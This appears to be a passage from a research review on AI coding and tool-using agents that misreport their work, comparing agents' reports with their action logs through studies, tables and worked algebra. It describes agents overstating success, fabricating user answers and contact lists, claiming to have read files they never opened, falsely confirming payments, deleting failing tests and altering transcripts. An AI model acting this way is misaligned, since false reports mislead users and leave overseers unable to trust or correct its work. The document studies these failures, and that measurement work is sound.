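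| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 |
| | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 |
| | Wrong object | 13 |
| | Wrong version | 12 |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Work is incomplete | 110 |
| | Code fails under a condition it was supposed to handle | 71 |
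| | A step or partial check passes for proof that the whole works | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanation (12.4%) | Unproven cause | 25 |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one subtype. The errors range from slips to failures of the whole task. One agent added four to-do items and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. Another told the user that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A third raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. A fourth said that a database's missing tables would now exist, but the routine it relied on discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

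Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported an action, the kind of error that a log shows most directly. OverclaimBench deals entirely with what agents did and did not read. Yang and colleagues' percentages cover only false claims that users caught and agents conceded, which may explain much of this difference. A developer who restarts the server and gets the same error will complain, but is unlikely to notice that the agent never opened a file.

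Yang and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports, one per session, to find out how common unfaithful claims are, whether or not anyone catches them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), of which 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The annotators did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. They counted a report as clean if its only doubtful claims were ones they could not resolve, so the true share may be higher. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of this sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

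### Why the rates run from 2% to 80%

Two further studies help explain why published rates differ so much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a judge model to look for "overselling" in sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. An agent oversells if its messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work, given the evidence the agent had. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that dealt with simulated airline, shop and telecom customers, and compared their claims of success with the final contents of the benchmark's database.

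| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims without support in the log | Claims | 35.3% |
| Advani | False claims of success | Failed customer-service tasks | 35.6% |
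| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | Reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaims | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaims and undisclosed gaps | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

Much of the spread comes from the denominator. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% falls to 54.6% if it includes the complete reviews, which had no gap to hide. Advani found 616 false claims of success, which is 35.6% of the failed tasks but only 6.2% of all tasks. Tang and colleagues' figure is a share of complaints, so it leaves out false claims that nobody challenged. It works out at about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. A share of complaints can also rise without any increase in false reports. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes over time, but the number of episodes of all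 kinds per user message fell over the same period.

Zhang's two figures differ because one counts only severe overselling, meaning cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them all as the user's decisions. In a case that counted as overselling but not as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not have seen it. Zhang's team aimed above all to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so the judge had to answer "not severe" whenever the transcript did not settle the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a log analysis should determine how much evidence it requires, and that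 someone looking for rare, dangerous incidents should worry more about missing one. By that standard, 1.8% is more useful as a minimum than as a best estimate.

The choice of tasks also matters. OverclaimBench consists of long, tedious reviews, while the developers in SWE-chat mostly wanted code. Rates vary widely even among ordinary coding sessions. Transluce found overselling in 5.7% of its own sessions and severe overselling in 0.1%, compared with 34.7% and 1.8% in SWE-chat. The judge and rules were the same, so the gap must come from the users, their projects or the models they chose.

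Three of the studies used SWE-chat and arrived at figures of around 35%, but one counted sessions, one reports and one claims, so the similar figures are not a replication. If 35.3% of claims lacked support and these were spread at random, about 82% of reports with four claims, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, would contain at least one. That is more than twice the share that Yang and colleagues found. Errors probably cluster in some reports, and the two teams may have used different criteria for an error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from their figure, because hand-checking showed that their judge model was unreliable.

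In a coding session like those in SWE-chat, the agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of overstating something and at least a one-in-fifty chance of doing so severely. A user who asks an agent for a long review should expect worse.

### Leniency, difficulty and the size of the error

Someone who prefers to treat the report and the log as two ratings can reply that counting errors ignores their size. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed 240 files after touching one. In another run, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", after touching 175. Each counts as one overclaim, but the first exaggerates by 239 files and the second by 46. Mean-level bias and limits of agreement both take the size of these gaps into account.

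Error counts also mix a model's general leniency towards its own work with the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose two invented models are equally candid. Both mislead the user in 60% of the short reviews they leave incomplete and in 90% of the long ones:

| | Short reviews left incomplete | Long reviews left incomplete | Misleading overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, of which 24 misleading | 10, of which 9 misleading | 66% |
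| Model B | 10, of which 6 misleading | 40, of which 36 misleading | 84% |

Model B looks much less honest only because more of its incomplete reviews were long. The same objection applies to the model comparison in OverclaimBench, since the rates varied strongly between tasks and the models left different tasks unfinished. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so its 85% covers only the proofs and the backlog and is not comparable with figures that cover all five.

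Harder tasks don't always produce more false reports. Advani also analysed AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do errands in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Among failed tasks where the agent reported a status, it claimed success in 88.2% at the easiest level, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the hardest. An agent that fails at an easy task may have done little before declaring it finished. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, while those that reported failure had made 37.

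Fact-checkers can accept most of these objections, which are about how to analyze verdicts after a checker has reached them. A verdict of "misleading" or "not misleading" can go into the same kind of analysis as a difference in file counts. Smyth and colleagues did part of this for their delegation experiment, using a regression with terms for the model and for delegation, but they pooled the five tasks, so the regression does not separate leniency from difficulty. When a claim contains a number, a checker can also easily record the size of the error next to the verdict. But fact-checkers can't accept a measure that treats the log as one more opinion or lets an invented action cancel out an unreported one.

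### Claims that a log cannot settle

A bigger difficulty for the fact-checking view is that many claims can't be clearly judged true or false. In Yang and colleagues' study, most of the claims that developers disputed were about outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe outcomes as what readers most need to check and what an action log is least able to confirm. Yang and colleagues had to set aside 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected, about one in seven, because the records did not establish the state of the work. The agent had conceded the point in all 56 cases, but that is weak evidence because models sometimes give in to users who are wrong.

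People can also disagree about what counts as support. One agent ran an installation command and reported that it had created a file called package-lock.json. According to the log, the file did not exist beforehand and the command succeeded. Yang and colleagues' annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automated detector rejected it because no later call had confirmed that the file was there. A checker who insists on such confirmation will reject many sensible inferences, but one who doesn't will miss cases where a command succeeds without its normal side effect.

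Even for claims about reading, the log shows only which text reached the model. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a planted error and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs it did, and said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, and the model had restated it in its correct form. The log shows that the model received the file, but not whether it checked the argument or, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, recognised a familiar proof and wrote down the usual version.

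Outcome claims often need evidence from outside the log. Advani could settle them because the benchmark's designers had specified what the database should contain at the end of each task. A developer's own project rarely has such a specification, so somebody has to inspect the result. It may help if the customer can do this. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, and agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failed tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. Advani treats it as a hypothesis that the customer's checks explain the lower rate, because telecom was the only setting with such checks and its tasks differ from the rest in other ways.

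## The view that the log is not independent of the report

An agent's report can be fact-checked against its log only if the agent did not also write the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that it did not, since the harness records the log and "the agent does not compose it".

They are right about who makes the entries. It also matters who determines what the entries contain, and whether the report and the log tend to be wrong about the same things. A record can be independent in one of these respects and not in the others:

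| Record | Who makes it | Who determines its content | How it could share errors with the self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videotape of the committee meeting | The researchers' cameras | The students, by acting | Hardly at all, since the students answered from memory |
| Supervisor's rating | The supervisor | The supervisor, judging the work that the employee lets them see | The supervisor may have read the employee's self-assessment |
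| Agent's log | The harness | The agent, through its requests, and the tools, through their results | The agent reads the log before it reports, and a mistaken agent may run the wrong checks |

The students determined what was on the tape, but this did no harm because the researchers wanted to know how the students had acted. Likewise, an agent determines what is in its log, but this does no harm when the log is used to check claims about the agent's actions. For claims about outcomes, however, the log contains only the evidence the agent chose to collect, and an agent that is wrong about its work may also be wrong about what to check.

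### How the agent shapes the log

The most common link between the log and the report is that the agent writes the report with the log in its context. When the voucher agent stated that it had read refunds.py, it could see the call and the text of the file, so its statement may only paraphrase call 4. This is fine for the user, who wants to know what happened, but the report adds confidence in the log only if it could have differed from the log.

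The agent's own words also get into the log. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, tested three models on 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees and booking flights. One agent had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook. It wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call attached nothing. Two steps earlier, it had noted in its reasoning that it would not be able to attach the file. Because the text of the email is part of the tool call, the log contains both the false sentence and the record that nothing was attached, and a checker has to know which of the two to treat as evidence of what the agent did.

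A script can have the same effect on the results of a tool call. The voucher agent might write one that starts the tests, ignores any errors and finishes by printing "All tests passed". The harness would record that line as output, and it would look much like the output of a real test program, even though the agent wrote it. A careful checker could find the fault by reading the script.

Delegation can also make a claim look like an observation, because a subagent's report typically comes back to the main agent as the result of a tool call. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

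The agent also decides which checks to run and how much of the output to keep. In Yang and colleagues' "All clean" case, the agent's filter kept a line about the number of files checked and dropped the rest. An agent that checks nothing is even less likely to be contradicted by its log. Some of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged by hand contained precise numbers, such as "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests", but the log showed a handful of edits and a commit, and nothing the agent had done in the session could confirm the number. A rule that penalises only contradicted claims, like the one in *AgentSWE*, would not penalise these, so it favours agents that verify little.

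An agent's actions can change the evidence used to check its report. An agent that can't make a failing test pass might delete the test, and a full test run would then succeed. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails and disabled its email client to protect confidential information. Anyone who then looked for the confidential message through that client would not have found it, whether or not it still existed elsewhere.

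### Genuine records of a false belief

In another of Baek and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to book a flight on a website, pay for it and enter it in the user's calendar. The agent clicked the "Pay" button, and the browser tool returned a prompt to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then said it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool result contains such a message, and a later snapshot still showed the payment form and the "Pay" button. The agent clicked something else, again waited without taking a snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in Google Calendar with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete and both flights were in the calendar.

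The report is right that the calendar events exist, and the log includes the calls that created them. If a checker took these events as evidence of the booking, the report and the evidence would agree, but only because both came from the same mistake. The harness recorded everything correctly, and Baek and colleagues could reconstruct the case because the records also include the unchanged payment form. A less thorough checker might stop at the calendar events, which come later and look more conclusive.

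On long projects, the agent may no longer be able to read the log of its early work. In AI Village, an experiment run by the organisation AI Digest, a group of agents pursue goals together over weeks and months, and the agents write their own memory. At the end of a session, the agent adds an entry, and the next session begins with the updated memory. When the memory grows too long, the organisers have the agent condense it. If the agent once noted that it had tested a feature, every later session starts from that note. Ten later reports that mention the test would then be repeating one claim rather than making ten independent ones.

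Agents can also pass errors to one another. In its review of 2025, AI Village says that OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real, which derailed the group for eight hours. An agent that searched for the list, or wrote to the others about it, would have left genuine log entries about something that never existed. The agents' agreement with one another was not evidence that the list existed, because they had all heard about it from o3.

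### How shared errors raise agreement

Shared errors make two sources agree better than their accuracy warrants, and some simple algebra shows by how much. Let $T$ be the true amount, such as the number of bugs that an agent really fixed in a session. $S$ is the number in its self-report, and $L$ is the number that appears from the log:

$$S = T + e, \qquad L = T + f$$

Suppose that $T$ and the errors $e$ and $f$ each have a variance of 1, and that neither error depends on $T$. Then $S$ and $L$ each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is $1 + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$. Their correlation is therefore

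$$r_{SL} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{2}$$

If the errors are independent, the correlation between $S$ and $L$ is 0.5. If the errors have a covariance of 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.75. The standard deviation of the differences between $S$ and $L$ falls from 1.41 to 1, so the limits of agreement narrow from ±2.77 to ±1.96 around the average difference. But the report is no more accurate, and its correlation with the truth is 0.71 in both cases.

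In the limiting case, the agent copies its report from a log that is wrong. Imagine an agent that works on bugs in five sessions and counts its successes with a script of its own, which marks a bug as fixed whenever the program no longer crashes. The agent reports whatever the script prints:

| Session | Bugs really fixed (T) | Bugs fixed according to the log (L) | Bugs fixed according to the report (S) |
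|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Between the report and the log, the correlation and Lin's coefficient are both 1, and the bias is zero. Compared with the true counts, the reported counts are two bugs too high on average and correlate at only 0.5. Checking the claims one at a time wouldn't reveal the error, because every number in the report matches the script's output.

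Agents needn't avoid reading their logs, because doing so can make their reports more accurate. Suppose that the agent in the algebraic example also inspects the code, forms a separate estimate with an independent error of variance 1, and reports the average of that estimate and the log's number. The report's correlation with the truth rises from 0.71 to 0.82, but its correlation with the log rises much more, from 0.5 to 0.87. If the errors of the report and the log were independent, the correlation between the two would be the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.82 × 0.71, or 0.58. Judging the report by its agreement with the log would therefore overstate its accuracy.

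All of this depends on the log being wrong about something. If $T$ is the number of files the agent opened and the log is complete, $f$ is zero and there is no error for the log and the report to share. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's argument therefore holds for actions. It is weaker for the results of those actions, because the log can accurately record what a script printed and still be misleading about the software.

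### What a mismatch means when the agent can read the log

The students on the committee had to recall how often they had interrupted someone, but an agent usually has the evidence in its context. Smyth and colleagues include this in their definition of an overclaim. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could have checked its tool calls and found that it had read one of the 240 proofs.

A refund case from Baek and colleagues is even harder to explain as forgetting. The agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. In a later message to the customer, it listed them anyway, including a "critical" risk level and a watchlist entry. It immediately recorded that it had informed the customer "without revealing internal risk flags". The list was formatted like a note to a supervisor, so the agent may have been mistaken about who would read it, but it can't have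 lost access to the flags, which were only a few lines further up.

Not all false reports are memory failures. In 2025, AI Village found 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, for instance by reporting actions they had never taken.

An agent can still forget, in a limited sense. A model can fail to use text that is in its context, especially when the relevant line is one of thousands. A false claim is even more excusable if a summary has replaced the early part of the log, or if a subagent did the reading and the main agent saw only its report. Researchers could allow for this by recording, for each false claim, whether the entry that contradicts it was in the context when the agent wrote its report. There is no equivalent test for a person who misreports last month's phone use, because nobody can look up what the person still remembered.

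The overclaims also limit the argument from dependence. If agents simply copied their reports from their logs, they would hardly ever make false claims about what they had read, but they made such claims in more than half of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Access to a record does not guarantee agreement with it, and it did not for the people who watched themselves on videotape in Robins and John's study.

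A mismatch over an action is therefore strong evidence against the report, because the agent had the correct answer available and still got it wrong. A match over an outcome supports the report much less, since the agent may only have repeated what its own script printed.

### Contaminated criteria and physicians' notes

Psychologists who study work have long worried about criteria that are not independent of what they are supposed to test. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The score may influence the rating as much as the employee's real ability does, or more, a problem called criterion contamination. If a researcher then found that the test predicts good decisions, the result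 would partly reflect the supervisor's knowledge of the score.

*Terms to Remember*, a textbook glossary, defines contamination more broadly, as anything in a criterion that isn't part of what the criterion is meant to measure. It uses "criterion deficiency" for cases where the criterion leaves out something important. A log used as evidence about outcomes can have both faults. It is contaminated when it includes a success message from the agent's own script, and deficient when it lacks the result of a test the agent never ran.

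When an agent reads the log before writing its report, the log influences the report rather than the reverse. It is as if an employee had seen the supervisor's form before filling in their own. The two forms would agree more closely, but the supervisor's rating would be no more or less accurate.

Medical records have a more basic problem, because physicians write the official account of their own work. Comparing a physician's memory of a visit with the notes would mostly show whether the physician was consistent. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) instead compared the notes with audio recordings of the conversations and observers' records of each step of the physical examination. They followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient visits in two hospitals. The researchers told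 the physicians that it was a time-and-motion study and revealed only afterwards that they were checking the notes. Three physicians, in addition to the nine, then withdrew their data.

Whoever extracted information from the notes did not see the observations for that visit, and whoever coded the observations did not see the notes. This kept one source from influencing how the researchers read the other. They then counted how many of the body systems in the notes, such as the heart or the skin, the physician had really asked about or examined:

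| What the notes covered | Systems documented | Systems confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 1,961 | 755 | 38.5% |
| Questions about symptoms, without blanket statements | 1,304 | 707 | 54.2% |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 | 53.2% |

The first two rows differ in whether they count a stock phrase. In 97 visits, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, or words to that effect, and the researchers took this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose to just over half. The last row covers only entries that an observer could verify, such as the result of listening to the lungs.

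Physicians seldom documented a relevant examination that they had not done. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked confirmation, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl and colleagues mention text that the software fills in automatically and payment rules that depend on documentation as likely influences, but their study did not test either. They say the results raise the possibility of inaccurate notes.

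Their data also allow a comparison of notes made with and without a scribe, who assisted in about half of the visits. Observation confirmed 36.7% of the symptom entries with a scribe and 40.1% without one. For the physical examination, the shares were 53.6% and 52.8%. The study was too small to rule out a difference, and physicians could edit what the scribe had written, but there is no sign here that a separate recorder made the notes more accurate. A harness is far more reliable than a scribe at recording that a call took place, but it is no better able than a scribe to check the content it receives.

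### Evidence that the agent does not control

Baek and colleagues advise judging a run by the state that the tools observed and the artifacts it left behind, not by the agent's narration. Their own flight case shows that this needs care, because the calendar events are artifacts too, yet they can only show what the agent believed. A checker has to look at what the claim is about, which here is the reservation on the booking site. The right check is easy to find in other cases, such as when *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Trying to open it would have exposed the false report.

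The final state of the environment can't replace the log, though, because it doesn't show which steps the agent took. The agent also helped to produce that state, for instance by deleting a failing test.

Records kept by outside parties are harder for an agent to influence. A bank's records show whether it received a payment, and a website shows which comments are on it. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the agents in AI Village, reported "7 technical comments" on GitHub, a site where developers share code, along with a reply from a project's maintainer. Claude Opus 4.8, another agent there, checked and found that nothing had posted. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for its own success then fell from 98 to about 30. This account comes from a summary in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*. A model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The account is therefore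 not firm evidence of what happened, but it does give a reason to check GitHub in such cases.

AI Digest similarly advises researchers using its *AI Village dataset* to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots. The dataset also contains daily summaries written by language models. AI Digest says these are inaccurate in places because the models could not see inside the agents' computer sessions. The summaries have to rely largely on what the agents told one another, so they are not a fully independent second source.

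Another remedy is to take the choice of checks away from the agent. A harness could take a snapshot after every click, whether or not the agent asks for one. In the flight case, the unchanged payment form would then have appeared in the agent's context before it announced that the payment had gone through. After the agent stops, a developer can also run tests that it could neither see nor edit. The simulated telecom customers in Advani's study provided a check of this kind, since they could check their own service.

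Smyth and colleagues' planted defects work in much the same way. The list of defects was complete before any agent ran, so an agent could not influence it by choosing what to read or how to describe what it read. The researchers confirmed that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the defect.

An independent check is better than none, but it has errors of its own. The two institutes in Baek and colleagues' study built separate test environments for the same tasks. On the six tasks designed in Singapore, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and in 35.0% of runs in Korea's. The model and the scoring criteria were the same, so much of the difference probably came from the environments.

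Asking the agent whether its report is correct adds less, because it answers from the same context. Asking a judge model that may share the agent's mistakes also adds less. Smyth and colleagues note that agents have sometimes altered their own transcripts. This is a reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

With an independent check, researchers can also estimate how much error the report and the log share. Let $V = T + g$ be the result of the check, where the error $g$ is unrelated to $T$, $e$ and $f$. As before, $e$ and $f$ must not depend on $T$. The report and the check then have only the truth in common, while the report and the log may also share errors:

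$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,V) = \mathrm{Var}(T), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(S,L) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$$

Subtracting the first covariance from the second leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$. In the earlier example with dependent errors, this is 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. The researcher needs a number from each of the three sources for the same runs, and the check must be independent. In the flight task, $V$ could be the booking site's count of paid reservations, but not the number of flights in the calendar, because the agent added those flights as a result of its false belief.

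## Whether leaving things out of a summary counts as under-reporting

The voucher agent made six tool calls, and its report mentions two of them, editing checkout.py and reading refunds.py. The omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to, which here is 4/6, or 67%. The report leaves out listing the folder, opening checkout.py and running two searches, and no developer would complain about that. A summary has to leave things out, because a report that listed every search would be no quicker to read than the log.

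But the developer did need to know that the agent had run no tests. If the agent had written "I ran no tests" instead of "All tests pass", the report would have been just as long and much more useful. Its omission rate would still be 67%, because a test that never ran has no entry in the log. Whether agents under-report therefore depends on what a report ought to contain, and we can't determine that by counting log entries.

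### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in SWE-chat, using 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions where they could compare a log with a final report, a model split the report into claims. Matching rules, backed up by a judge model, then linked each claim to at most one log entry. For a log $L$ and a report $R$, the omission rate is

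$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{\text{entries in } L \text{ that some claim in } R \text{ matches}}{\text{all entries in } L}$$

The mean was 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. In the median session they referred to 5.1%.

A further measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, using six types such as reading, writing and executing. The F1 score compares this list with the log:

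$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{actions in both}}{\text{actions in the list} + \text{actions in the log}}$$

It would be 1 if the list had the right number of actions of each type. The mean was 0.202.

Both results largely reflect how short the reports are relative to the logs. A claim can match only one action, so a typical report, with four claims about 59 actions, could cover at most about 7% of the log. The median of 5.1% is not far below that. The mean is higher because it gives short sessions the same weight as long ones, and four claims can cover 40% of a session with ten actions. The whole collection contains about 20,600 claims, so even if each matched a different action, they would cover less than 6% of the tool calls.

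The F1 score has a similar ceiling. If the model listed four actions, one for each claim, and all four were right, the score against a log of 59 actions would be 8/63, or 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out this limit when they reject a similar formula for another of their measures, but it applies to recoverability too.

They describe their omission rate as conservative because the judge model, which failed a check against hand coding, tended to give agents too much credit. But the rule of one action per claim inflates the rate. If an agent edits twelve files and reports "I renamed the function in all twelve files", the measure counts one edit as reported and eleven as omitted.

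Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that reports are inevitably shorter than logs. They write that what matters is how much shorter the reports are and what they leave out. The omission rate gives every action the same weight, so it can't show what kinds of actions a report leaves out. Only 1,148 of the tool calls, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes. Reports that mentioned everything except these commands would have an almost perfect score.

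The abstract also overstates one result, that neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed human correction. In the body of the paper, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5), after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. That is about one more unmentioned action in a session of 59 actions, too small a difference for a developer to use as a warning sign.

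### Reports that resemble the plan

Some omissions matter because they hide a change of plan. Catalan and colleagues observed engineers who followed the planning but not the work. A developer who does this relies on the report to learn where the agent departed from the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports stay closer to the plan than to the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the six action types and defined the divergence between a plan $P$ and a log $L$ as

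$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the voucher agent had announced that it would read the payments files, fix the bug and run the tests. Its plan would be read, write, execute, and its log is four reads, a write and another read. They have read and write in common, so the divergence is 1/3.

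The repair index compares how much of the report fits the plan with how much fits the log:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

If the agent reported only that it had fixed the bug and that the tests pass, its report would be coded as two steps, write and execute. The plan contains both steps and the log contains only the write, so the index is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive value means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the logged work.

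Average divergence from the plan was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan. Reports did not generally favour the plan. The median repair index was exactly zero, and it was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three sequences. But the index rose with divergence (Spearman rank correlation 0.548), so reports tended to resemble the plan more when agents had departed further from it.

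Part of this correlation comes from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, then any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the repair index can't be positive. More generally, a fraction Div of the planned steps is missing from the log, and the report can match the plan better than the log only by including some of those steps. It follows that

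$$\text{Rep} \le \text{Div} \times \frac{|P|}{|R|}$$

A higher divergence thus raises the maximum possible repair index, whatever the agent writes. At the medians of six planned steps and four claims, this limit stops mattering once divergence reaches two thirds, so it can't explain differences among the sessions that departed furthest from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the sequences, but that does not remove the limit. Swapping reports between sessions at random and recalculating the correlation could test for its effect. Any correlation that remained would come from the definitions or from what agents' reports have in common. Only the amount by which the original correlation exceeded it would be evidence that agents write their reports to fit their own plans.

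### Questions that a report should answer

Researchers can ask what a reader learns from the report instead of counting actions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, with a study they call CTXGAP. They gave agents 37 real bugs from open-source Python projects. In each session, the agent investigated the bug, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks. After each of these four stages, a model extracted facts from the session record, such as failed attempts and decisions, and wrote questions about them with reference answers.

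The final set contained 4,799 questions. The same model answered them from the agent's reports and from the full context, which included the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls. A judge model gave each answer full, half or no credit. The researchers also put the questions to a copy of the agent, which scored 93.6%.

| What the reader received | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
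| The latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full context was 40.7 points. It was 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent had actually fixed the bug, so it also occurs when the agent succeeds. When a different model wrote, answered and graded a separate set of questions, the gap was 39.8 points.

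These figures are more informative than the omission rate, because a general statement can answer several questions and a long list of trivial actions may answer none. They still don't show that the agents wrote bad reports, since a summary that short has to leave some questions unanswered. The reports were only 4% as long as the full context and earned more than half the score that the full context did.

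It therefore matters which questions a summary fails to answer. In one session, the agent discovered that its fix could make certain websites crash with a server error, instead of logging a user out, if the user changed their password and then visited from another device. The reports did not mention this, though a developer would certainly want to know it before releasing the fix. In another session, the agent wrote two small test scripts, and its report mentioned the test without naming the scripts or explaining what each one did. A reader could not answer a question about the scripts from that report, but many developers would not have asked one.

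To separate these cases, Xu and colleagues had two language models label 200 of the questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor decide what to do next or assess progress or risk. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full context 91.4%, a gap of 36.1 points. By the models' judgment, reports therefore leave out a good deal that matters, but no human supervisor checked the labels.

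A good summary should also keep a larger share of the relevant information than of the irrelevant. In the sample, the gap was smaller for relevant questions than for irrelevant ones. But when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the full set of questions, the gap was larger for relevant questions under one model's labels. So the study does not establish whether agents select the more useful facts.

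Another experiment tested whether facts missing from the reports affect a supervisor's decisions. A model playing the supervisor wrote the next instruction to the agent twice, first from the reports alone and then with one fact added. Its instructions changed 18.9 percentage points more often when the fact had been missing from the reports than when the reports had already conveyed it. But in a small hand check, only one of seven new instructions clearly addressed the added fact, so the supervisor may have been reacting more to the presence of new text than to its content.

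### When a mention is not enough

Checking only whether a report mentions something can miss much of what the report fails to convey. Xu and colleagues asked two people to examine 195 facts that readers had failed to recover. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the shortfall came from facts the report mentioned in too little detail, and 34% to 42% from facts it didn't mention at all. The estimates are uncertain enough that the share due to insufficient detail may be less than half. The two test scripts are an example of insufficient detail, which suggests that some of the missing detail is unimportant.

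The researchers tried adding text about 99 facts that a report had mentioned too briefly. Mentioning a fact again made no detectable difference to the scores, but adding evidence from the session raised them by 18.9 points compared with another mention. The researchers could see the answers when they chose this evidence, and some of it nearly repeated them. Without the cases of heavy overlap, the gain was 13.8 points.

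If an agent says "I ran into a problem with the test database" but not whether the problem is still there, that is of little help to the user. The sentence would still count as a reference to the failed command when calculating the omission rate, just as a full explanation would.

### What agents can answer and what they volunteer

The agents in CTXGAP answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but their reports supported correct answers to only 52.0%. Anyone who asked the agents could get the missing information. Researchers who have the record can write a question about each fact in it, but a developer who has never heard of the password problem has no reason to ask about it.

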